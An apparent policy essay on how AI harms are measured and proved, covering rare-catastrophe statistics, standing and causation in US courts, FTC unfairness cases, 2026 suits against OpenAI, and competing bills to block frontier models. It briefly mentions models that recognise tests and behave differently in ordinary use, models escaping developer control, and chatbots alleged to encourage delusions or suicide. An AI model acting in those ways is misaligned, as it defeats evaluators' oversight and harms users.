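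Road deaths are so rare that measuring their rate takes a lot of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they would need 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have only recently driven about that far, so their record is much better evidence about injuries than about deaths.

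The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking a model 30,000 versions of the same question provides much less information than running 30,000 different tests. Attackers also look for weaknesses that the tests missed, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

In measuring the risk of catastrophe, the release of a whole model is in effect a single trial. Suppose companies have released 40 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7.5 per cent for the risk from each model. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Yet assessors under the FRONTIER Act might have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100. There have been too few releases for that, so the assessors would have to rely on expert judgement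 and on tests of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe.

### Adding harms up

Suppose two AI systems each cause the same small loss to 1,000 people in a city of 100,000. One system's victims are scattered at random, while the other's all live in one poor neighbourhood. The total harm is equal, but Beckers and colleagues argue that we would feel quite differently about the two cases. They suggest adding a penalty when the average harm to an identifiable group is much higher than the average harm to everyone. Somebody still has to choose the groups, the permitted gap and the size of the penalty.

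Different kinds of harm are even harder to combine. If a headache counts for anything, a simple sum implies that enough headaches are worse than one premature death, which most people would reject. California's definition of catastrophic risk avoids this problem by counting deaths and serious injuries equally. This makes the total easy to calculate, but legislators chose that weighting.

Some harms have no agreed unit of measurement. Suppose a few AI companies gain so much influence that governments can no longer easily refuse them. We could add up their market shares, lobbying budgets or government contracts, and use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to calculate how concentrated their markets were, but none of these figures would measure the companies' power. A company with a small market share might still run software that a defence ministry can't do without. We also have no clear baseline,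 because nobody knows how much influence the same companies would have had without AI.

Concentrated power, which antitrust judges also used to worry about, could be one of AI's most serious effects even though we lack a measure of it. That lack is a reason to doubt any particular estimate of the harm, but it isn't evidence that the harm is small.

### A ranking by quality of measurement

| Rank | Harm | What people count | Usual baseline | Main weakness |
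|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death, injury and property damage | Casualties, crashes, repair costs | People doing the same task | Most AI systems lack a denominator as good as miles |
| 2 | Discrimination | Selection rates | The more successful group | A gap can have a fair explanation |
| 3 | Fraud | Money lost | Fraud without AI | Victims under-report, and nobody can observe the baseline |
| 4 | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Success in test tasks | People with only the internet | Results date quickly and may not predict real attacks |
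| 5 | Psychological harm and manipulation | Symptoms, changes of opinion | Similar people without the chatbot | Severe harm is rare and has many causes |
| 6 | Loss of human control | Behaviour in tests | None agreed | No accepted measure |
| 7 | Concentrated power | Indirect signs, such as market share | None agreed | No agreed unit |

This ranking is a judgement, and some of the positions are close. Discrimination ranks above fraud because the people needed for the comparison are in the same set of records, even though fraud can be measured in money, which is a clearer unit. Help with weapons and cyberattacks ranks above psychological harm because researchers can assign people to groups at random and see the results within weeks. One could argue for the opposite order, since a questionnaire measures distress itself, while a laboratory task is several steps away from an attack.

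Ordinary accidents are the easiest AI harms to measure because they happen often enough to count. The mass-casualty disasters in the American frontier AI laws are measured in the same unit, but their probability is about as hard to estimate as that of loss of control.

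## Which AI harms could be proved before a court or agency?

Measuring a harm is only part of proving it. Someone with the right to sue also has to convince a judge or an agency that the law counts the harm as an injury and that the defendant caused it. Some AI harms that researchers can measure quite well fail on one of these points, and disasters that haven't happened yet are even harder to prove.

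### Who has a case?

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer refused because a credit report from TransUnion gave his name as a possible match for one on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of these people lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and they could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody had shown that their alerts ever left TransUnion's files. The Court compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer.

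Congress had passed a law letting people sue over carelessly kept credit files, but the Court held that breaking a law does not by itself injure anybody. A plaintiff's injury must resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as physical harm, lost money or a damaged reputation. The defendant must also have caused it, and a court must be able to remedy it.

Someone who loses a job because of biased software can meet this test, but someone who got the job despite the software's unfair score looks more like the people whose alerts stayed in the files. Most citizens would also lack standing to sue in federal court over an AI company's failure to publish its safety framework.

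The Court also distinguished risk from injury. A person who faces only a risk of future harm generally can't get damages for it, but can ask for an order to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Anyone who wants a federal court to stop a dangerous AI model therefore has to show that the risk is imminent and substantial before the court will consider the merits.

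State courts set their own rules on standing, and state attorneys general enforcing consumer protection laws usually don't have to show that they were injured themselves. But even a plaintiff with standing can be unable to recover a real loss. In 2015 a gas leak in Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and nearby shops lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that shops with no injury or property damage couldn't recover those losses in a negligence case. If an AI agent knocked out a payment network for a week, shops that lost only sales could face the same problem, even if their accounts showed exactly how much they had lost.

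### Proving what caused an injury

In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct more probably than not caused the injury. Plaintiffs who rely on statistics can fail this test even when the statistics are right. Suppose again that a chatbot raises the yearly suicide rate among its users from 15 to 18 in every 100,000. The chatbot accounts for three of the 18 deaths, so a family with no other evidence can show only a 17 per cent chance that it caused their relative's death, and all 18 families would lose.

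In 1995, a federal appeals court required parents who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show statistically that the drug more than doubled the risk. The court reasoned that otherwise most of the affected children would probably have had the defects anyway.

Chat records can help because they provide evidence about one person. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, took his own life, and relied heavily on his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI used the same conversations in its defence. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. A jury can weigh evidence like this, but it can't observe what Adam would have done without the chatbot.

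Causation is even harder to prove when a criminal uses the model. The developer can argue that the criminal's decision caused the harm, and that a search engine would have been nearly as useful. But courts sometimes hold a company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen. Under the state frontier laws, the model need only have contributed materially to a disaster, though those laws don't compensate victims. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

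### The FTC's unfairness test

The FTC can act for consumers without finding one who is willing to sue. Besides unfair methods of competition, it can challenge unfair practices towards consumers. Under a 1994 statute, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- It "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers".
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
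- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

The FTC once had much more freedom to decide which practices were unfair. In 1964 it said it would also consider whether a practice offended public policy, or was immoral or unscrupulous. In 1978 it proposed restricting television advertising to children, and the *Washington Post* accused it of trying to be a "national nanny". Congress let the agency's funding lapse briefly in 1980. That December the FTC issued a policy statement that made consumer injury its main test and dropped immorality as a separate ground. Congress later wrote the three conditions into law and added that public policy could support a finding of unfairness but not be its primary basis.

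At about the same time, antitrust law and the FTC's unfairness test both moved from a list of broad values to injuries that someone could show with evidence. The unfairness test went further by requiring the FTC to weigh the injury against the benefits, which judges in antitrust cases usually avoid doing.

The 1980 statement said most cases would involve financial harm, or sometimes harm to health or safety. It excluded trivial and speculative harms, and said emotional distress would not ordinarily be enough. But it allowed the agency to add up small losses to many people. The unfairness test could therefore cover a fraud made up of many small thefts, which California's single-incident rule would probably leave out.

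The FTC's best-known AI case under this test was against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, staff followed, searched or publicly accused people whom the system had wrongly matched, including an 11-year-old girl. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops for a single photograph. Shoppers couldn't reasonably avoid the harm because the company didn't tell them about the technology. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, so no judge decided whether the FTC had proved its case.

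Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could turn a few words into a detailed product review, including specifics the user had never supplied. In 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and that the tool was likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering the review feature. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the agency had not shown that anyone had posted a fake review written with the tool.

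In December 2025 the agency, now led by Andrew Ferguson, one of those dissenters, reopened and cancelled the order. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation. The evidence and the statute were the same as in 2024, but the commissioners were willing to infer less from a tool's potential for misuse and gave more weight to its legitimate uses.

### The 2026 suits

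Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

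Unlike the families, the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death if they can prove that OpenAI misled people about safety. The deaths would still be evidence that the product was dangerous, and would probably affect the size of any penalty.

A second kind of suit asks courts to prevent harm. On 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

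California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court made that requirement easier for organisations to meet in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue over an insurer's policy because the association had spent staff time responding to it. Nonprofits that have spent money responding to AI risks could make a similar argument. A federal court would be less receptive, since the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a group can't gain standing to sue just by spending money to oppose something.

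The leaders' warnings are good evidence that a disaster is foreseeable, but weaker evidence of how likely it is or which company's model would cause it. The defendants can also argue that an order against five developers wouldn't remove the danger, because other developers would continue. Both kinds of suit were still new in early December, as the eight states had filed less than two months earlier and the nonprofits about three weeks earlier.

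### Who goes to court first?

Congress could avoid some of these difficulties by giving the government the power to block models. The proposals differ mainly in whether officials must persuade a judge before they block a model or only defend their decision afterwards.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make the government go to court first. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes the test slightly differently, as whether the model would "imminently risk" harm on that scale.

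To block an AI model, the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An independent evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that Commerce would still have to make its own detailed case, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would hurt the developer, its users and the public.

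The Senate talks reported in September took the opposite approach. According to Stan, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have, so it was unclear how closely a judge would review a decision to block a model.

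The FRONTIER Act would also let the government act first, and its text is far more specific. Under the version introduced in the U.S. House, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based only on a preliminary view that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would get a warning and a chance to fix the problem unless the Secretary decided there was no time.

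If the Secretary provisionally suspends a model, the company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but can choose the official who runs the hearing. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model offline, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons before the provisional one expires. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. Courts generally can't intervene until the final order is issued. The company can then sue, but a judge can overturn the order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful.

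The order could ban the model completely or stop only certain users or uses. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that a violation could cost up to $10 million a day and that wilful violations would be crimes.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to ask a court for an order, as it usually does to stop a merger. But the draft requires an imminent risk, while merger law requires only a reasonable probability of harm. The draft also has no equivalent of merger law's presumption of harm based on market shares, though judges might in practice presume harm when an evaluator has given a warning.

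### Anthropic and its critics

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. He argued that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can with dangerous workplaces and chemicals. But he accepted that the standard couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

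On 12 June the Commerce Department had required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Hashim thinks the draft puts the company's interests ahead of safety, but he still describes it as the target of "a capricious executive branch". An official who can stop a product without first persuading anyone can also threaten to stop it for political reasons.

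Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously but draws the opposite conclusion from the June order. He says officials can already take a model down first and argue later, so a formal power with a quick route to court would be better than improvised orders. He also rejects the comparison with workplaces and chemicals, because mistakes with frontier AI could be impossible to undo.

The workplace comparison supports Anthropic's choice of a court, but not a threshold of more than 50 casualties. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Labor Secretary must ask a judge to stop an imminent danger, and can get a short-term order without first notifying the employer. But the danger need only be one that "could reasonably be expected" to cause death or serious physical harm before the slower enforcement process can remove it, and a threat to one worker's life is enough.

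Another critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. A judge would presumably consider both, since the case would be about the model's danger. But when a law mentions only one of two harms, lawyers will argue that Congress wanted that one to count for more.

Calvin also says the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Besides requiring Commerce to go to court, it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc reports that it would also bar any other federal agency or official from suspending one. Cimino said that it wouldn't replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. Both accounts could be right if the government could still limit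 who uses a model but not suspend it, though the June order shows how little the two can differ. The FRONTIER Act would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but that procedure is much easier to use than the draft's.

Anthropic had earlier considered a less demanding approach. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy essay it published in June, said the government should be able to block or deter models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Anthropic's detailed framework, published the same month, listed several ways to do this. One would require the agency to go to court, but let it impose temporary measures in an imminent emergency. Those measures would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. Another would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the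 risk. One listed violation was an evaluator's finding of significant risk. A company spokesperson told Politico that the October draft represented the framework's proposals, but "imminent" is a much harder test to meet than "significant".

### A 3 per cent chance of a $2 billion incident

Suppose experts estimate that a model has a 3 per cent chance each year of contributing to a cyberattack that causes $2 billion of property damage. The model would act without human oversight, so California's law would cover this kind of attack. The expected loss is 3 per cent of $2 billion, or $60 million a year.

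A private citizen would be very unlikely to get a case into federal court. If the attack would hurt 100,000 of America's roughly 330 million people, one person's chance of being a victim is about one in 110,000 a year. A company that ran an obvious target, such as a payment network, would have a better claim.

California's test is whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". A 3 per cent yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster is foreseeable, since experts have already described the risk, and probably material, because a sensible company would spend money to reduce it. The developer would then have to manage the risk under its own safety framework, but it could still release the model.

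The FTC would have to show that the model was "likely to cause substantial injury". Two billion dollars is substantial, but a 3 per cent chance is far from "likely" if that means more probable than not. At 3 per cent a year, the cumulative chance of an attack wouldn't pass 50 per cent until the 23rd year.

The FTC has argued for a looser reading of "likely." It brought a case against LabMD, a medical testing company, after strangers could get a file with data on about 9,300 patients through a file-sharing program. Nobody had shown that any patient suffered identity theft as a result. The FTC's administrative law judge dismissed the case in 2015 because harm was possible but not probable. The commissioners reversed him the next year, reasoning that a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large, even if its probability was low. A federal appeals court doubted that "likely" could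 cover something with a low likelihood. In 2018 it threw out the FTC's order for being too vague, so it never settled what "likely" means.

Even on the looser reading, the FTC would have to compare the injury with the benefits, and a popular model's benefits to its users could easily exceed $60 million a year. The agency would do better to challenge a missing safeguard than the whole model. If a $5 million filter would cut the yearly chance of harm from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, it would save $40 million in expected damage, so releasing the model without it would be hard to justify.

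"Imminent" can mean that the disaster is about to happen. The chance of an attack over the next 45 days is about 0.4 per cent. A judge who read Anthropic's draft this way would refuse to block the model unless the government had more specific evidence, such as messages from a gang using the model to prepare an attack.

But "imminent" can also describe a threat that exists now and may do its damage later, a reading the Supreme Court endorsed in a 1996 hazardous waste case. The FRONTIER Act's definition fits this reading because it covers a "present" catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could therefore suspend the model, even though the Act's assessors might approve it because its benefits exceed $60 million a year.

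Changing the probability or the damage shows how each word affects the result. The rows for "likely" apply only that part of the FTC's test and leave out the comparison with benefits.

| Test | 3% yearly chance of $2 billion | 3% yearly chance of $200 billion | 60% yearly chance of $900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Foreseeable and material" risk above $1 billion | Probably met | Met | Not met |
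| "Likely", if it means more probable than not | Not met | Not met | Met |
| "Likely", if a low chance of a large injury is enough | Probably met | Met | Met |
| "Imminent" risk above $1 billion, if the disaster must be about to happen | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| "Imminent" risk above $1 billion, if the risk need only exist now | Probably met | Met | Not met |

Making the disaster a hundred times larger doesn't change any "not met" in the table, but reading "likely" or "imminent" differently changes the result for the first two models. Size still matters for tests with a $1 billion threshold. The third model fails all of them, although its expected loss of $540 million a year is nine times the first model's.

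The burden of proof can be just as important. Suppose one respected expert puts the yearly chance of harm at 3 per cent, another at one in 3,000, and the judge finds both estimates reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has failed to persuade the judge, so the model stays available. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can choose the higher estimate, and the judge will probably let the order stand because the choice wasn't arbitrary. Under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, the company would have to resolve the doubt. Disagreements like this will be common because there are so few frontier models to learn from.

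Blocking the first model may still be unwise. If it earns $10 billion a year, a 45-day suspension would cost about $1.2 billion in sales and avoid only about $7.5 million in expected damage. Sales are a rough measure of a model's value, but the gap is so large that Anthropic's caution looks reasonable here. If the possible disaster would cost $5 trillion, the same suspension would avoid almost $19 billion in expected damage and be well worth it. Yet a judge who thought "imminent" meant "about to happen" would have to refuse both requests.

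## What can oversight enforce when harm cannot be proved?

A regulator that can't prove harm may still be able to prove something else. In merger cases, American courts let the government rely on market shares instead of proving that prices will rise. Legislators can also impose fixed duties on some companies or ban a practice outright, so that the regulator only has to prove a breach. AI laws use similar methods, although none of the frontier laws yet treats a model's size as evidence that it is dangerous.

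### A 30 per cent market share

In the early 1960s, Philadelphia National Bank, the second largest of 42 commercial banks in the area, wanted to merge with Girard Trust Corn Exchange Bank, the third largest. A trial judge allowed the merger, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) without requiring a forecast of what borrowers would pay.

The Court reasoned that some mergers are so likely to reduce competition that a judge should stop them unless clear evidence shows they would do no harm. Such a merger gives one company an "undue percentage share" of the market and makes the market significantly more concentrated. Here the merged bank would have had at least 30 per cent of the market, and the share of the two largest banks would have risen from 44 to 59 per cent. The Court didn't decide whether a smaller share could be enough, though it noted that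 scholars had suggested thresholds of 20 or 25 per cent.

Companies can rebut this structural presumption. In *General Dynamics* (1974), the government relied on two coal producers' shares of past sales. But one of them had committed most of its coal reserves under long-term contracts and had little left to compete with, so the Supreme Court allowed the merger. In 1990 a federal appeals court explained that the companies only have to produce evidence against the presumption. If they do, the government still has to persuade the judge that the merger would probably harm competition.

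### Computation and revenue

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois also have numerical thresholds, but these determine only who has to comply. A model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition). A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of pieces of training text. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion pieces of text would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

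Under the state laws, a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue has extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the June discussion draft in Congress would also have required $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue and a company with $600 million train identical models above the threshold. The state laws would give both companies duties, with more for the larger one, while the draft would have left the start-up out. Revenue is a sensible way to judge whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.

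The EU's AI Act comes closer to a presumption. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk. But if the developer loses that argument, the model is still legal and the developer only has more duties to meet.

An AI law could copy *Philadelphia National Bank* more closely by presuming that a model above some threshold of training computation is unsafe to release until its developer shows otherwise. In 1963 the Court could rely on economic theory, and some evidence, that markets with few sellers have less competition. Nobody has comparable evidence that models trained with 10^26 operations cause disasters, so crossing such a threshold is a better reason to inspect a model than to block its release.

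### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives large online platforms fixed duties without requiring proof of harm in each case. A company normally comes under it if it meets two kinds of threshold:

- It had at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the service in at least three member states.
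- For each of the last three years, its service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

These figures create a presumption that the company is a "gatekeeper" between businesses and their customers. The company can challenge that presumption, as Samsung successfully did for its web browser. But it can't avoid the duties by showing that its conduct makes the market more efficient, as it might in an antitrust case.

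Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), for example, gatekeepers can't rank their own services above competitors' in search results or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. An American plaintiff would have to show how either practice affected competition. The European Commission has to show only that the company broke the rule, and it can then fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

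The main duties took effect for the first six gatekeepers in March 2024. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what app developers could tell customers. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying a subscription and letting it combine their personal data for advertising. Both companies appealed. The Commission also reached a preliminary view that Google favoured its own services in search results. In January 2026 it began specifying how Google should share search data and open Android features to competing AI services.

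The Apple and Meta decisions came about 13 months after the Commission opened its investigations. In an earlier antitrust case, the Commission took almost seven years to decide that Google had unfairly promoted its own shopping service, and the appeals took another seven. The DMA has therefore made enforcement faster, though one old case is a rough comparison. But companies now dispute what counts as compliance. Meta changed its advertising choices several times, and in December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer users a new option with less personalised advertising.

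The drawback of this speed is that a duty applies even where it does more harm than good. Apple has delayed some features in Europe and blames the Digital Markets Act. If a duty does leave users worse off, Apple would have to persuade legislators to change the law, because proving this to the Commission is usually no defence.

### Safety frameworks, reports and audits

The duties in the frontier AI laws are also much easier to enforce than a ban on causing harm. A state can check whether a company published its safety framework or reported an incident on time without estimating the chance of a disaster. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, developers must also review the framework every year, publish important changes within 30 days, and publish a report with each new frontier model on its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic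 risk in that report.

Under the DMA, legislators decided what Apple must let app developers do, but under the frontier laws, each large developer writes most of its own safety rules and then has to follow them. Suppose one company promises to test every month whether its model can help with biological weapons, and misses one test in a year. Another promises one test a year and carries it out. The first company has broken the law and the second hasn't, even though the first ran eleven tests that year and the second ran one. Companies may therefore have a reason to promise less.

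Independent audits can reduce this problem if auditors judge the safety measures as well as whether the company kept its promises. Illinois will require outside audits of large developers. The June draft would have gone further, with licensed auditors examining each large developer every six months, seeing unredacted documents, and judging whether the developer was doing enough about catastrophic risk. The auditors would still have had no agreed way to measure that risk, and their independence would have mattered a great deal.

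The penalties are small compared with the DMA's. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for counting as large. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 per cent, which would be $50 million for the same company. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeated violations. The June draft would have counted each day as a separate violation, so a company that ignored a duty for a month could have owed about $30 million.

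### Banning a named practice

Some AI practices have so little value that legislators can ban them outright, much as courts ban price fixing under the per se rule. Nudification apps, which use AI to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, are one example. The EU's ban on them applied from 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

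The humiliation and fear that these images cause are hard to measure. But under a ban, a regulator only has to show what the app does, and doesn't need to measure the harm or find a victim willing to testify. So a harm that is hard to measure can still be fairly easy to prevent if one recognisable practice causes it and that practice has few good uses.

American federal law still requires some proof of harm in this area. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an AI-generated intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. That requirement may be reasonable for a law that can send people to prison, but the law applies to the person who publishes the image and leaves the app available to the next user.

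The AI Act has other bans of this kind. Since February 2025, for example, it has banned companies from building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. They also can't use AI to infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

Flat bans work less well for general-purpose tools. An ordinary image editor may be able to produce fake nudes, but banning it would also stop people from restoring family photographs. The regulator then has to decide whether the editor's safeguards are good enough, which is much closer to applying an open standard. For loss of control, legislators can't yet name a practice narrow enough to ban. Developers couldn't tell from a ban on "models that escape human control" what to avoid, because it would describe only the disaster.

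### Compliance on paper

Suppose a hospital will buy diagnostic software only from companies that supply certain safety documents. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why a company might supply the documents but do too little about the danger.

The software company decides how easy its product is for others to check and how much to spend on reducing harm. The hospital sees both decisions but buys the software whenever it meets a minimum level of checkability. The hospital can then pay to monitor the software. If the software does harm and somebody has evidence of it, the company expects to pay a penalty.

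In this model the company always chooses the minimum level of checkability, because going further would cost more, win no extra sales and make a penalty more likely. It then reduces harm only as much as the expected penalty makes worthwhile. If switching to another supplier is expensive, the hospital also monitors less, because evidence of a problem is less useful when it can't easily leave.

In Burnat and Davidson's example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the company does nothing, and society would be better off on balance if the company reduced it to zero. When switching costs are high, the company reduces it only to 37 per cent. Making it easier to switch lowers the figure to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The audits have the larger effect. Even at less than half the strength assumed in the example, they would reduce the chance of harm to zero,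 however hard it was to switch.

The documents can also help, because they make harm easier to prove. In the same example, suppose switching is so expensive that the hospital doesn't monitor at all. Raising the minimum level of checkability from 0.2 to 0.5 would then cut the chance of harm from 42 to 21 per cent. So a law that requires more paperwork can improve safety, but only if a regulator can use the paperwork as evidence.

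Incident reports also help in the model, because they give the regulator evidence that the company's customers might never find. Their effect depends on how many incidents reach the regulator in a usable form and on what happens next. California's rule on stolen model weights would give the regulator few reports, because it applies only after a death or injury.

Burnat and Davidson chose their figures to illustrate the argument, so they are not forecasts. They cite research showing that AI companies only partly kept their voluntary commitments to the White House, which is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it. The model also covers only one company, and everybody knows its risk. Because its penalties come after harm, the model is more useful for thinking about faulty hospital software than about catastrophes that no company could afford to pay for.

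### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A safety rule can also lead one company to leave safety work to another. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for hospitals. The developer brings the product to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Customers pay more for a safer product, the two companies share the revenue, and each improvement costs more than the last.

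In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If the two companies split the revenue equally, then without regulation the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. The table compares this with two kinds of regulation.

| Minimum safety required | Safety after developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
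|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Requiring the specialist to meet a minimum safety level of 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though it was already above that level without the rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety. Its revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves 0.06 in costs and ends up slightly better off. The specialist does all the work to reach the minimum and stops there.

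Laufer and colleagues use a minimum of 0.49 in their own example. They prove that in this version of the model, some weak rule for the specialist alone will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The last row shows that if both companies have strong enough minimums, each can invest without worrying that the other will do less than its share, so safety and both companies' profits rise.

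These results depend on customers being able to recognise safety and willing to pay for it. That seems plausible for a hospital buying software that could injure its patients, but less so when the risk is that somebody else's customer will use the same AI model to make a weapon. They also require the regulator to measure safety accurately and enforce the minimum perfectly, which is rarely possible with the harms that make these substitutes necessary. Still, the results give a good reason not to put every duty on the companies that use AI. The state frontier laws avoid this mistake by placing their duties on developers.

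### Thresholds that go stale

A fixed threshold can stop covering the right companies or models as technology changes. Suppose training a model with dangerous abilities takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, and better methods halve that figure every year. In two years, a company could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the state laws wouldn't cover it.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI relied too heavily on pretraining as the route to better models. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Caputo pointed to signs that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and that companies were getting better results by giving models more time to reason when people used them. California's threshold includes the computation developers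 use for later stages of training, but not the computation a model uses to answer questions.

Caputo was right about reasoning but wrong about the pretraining wall. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from other methods. Then pretraining began to improve quickly again. A law designed around what drove progress in 2024 would therefore have been out of date by 2026.

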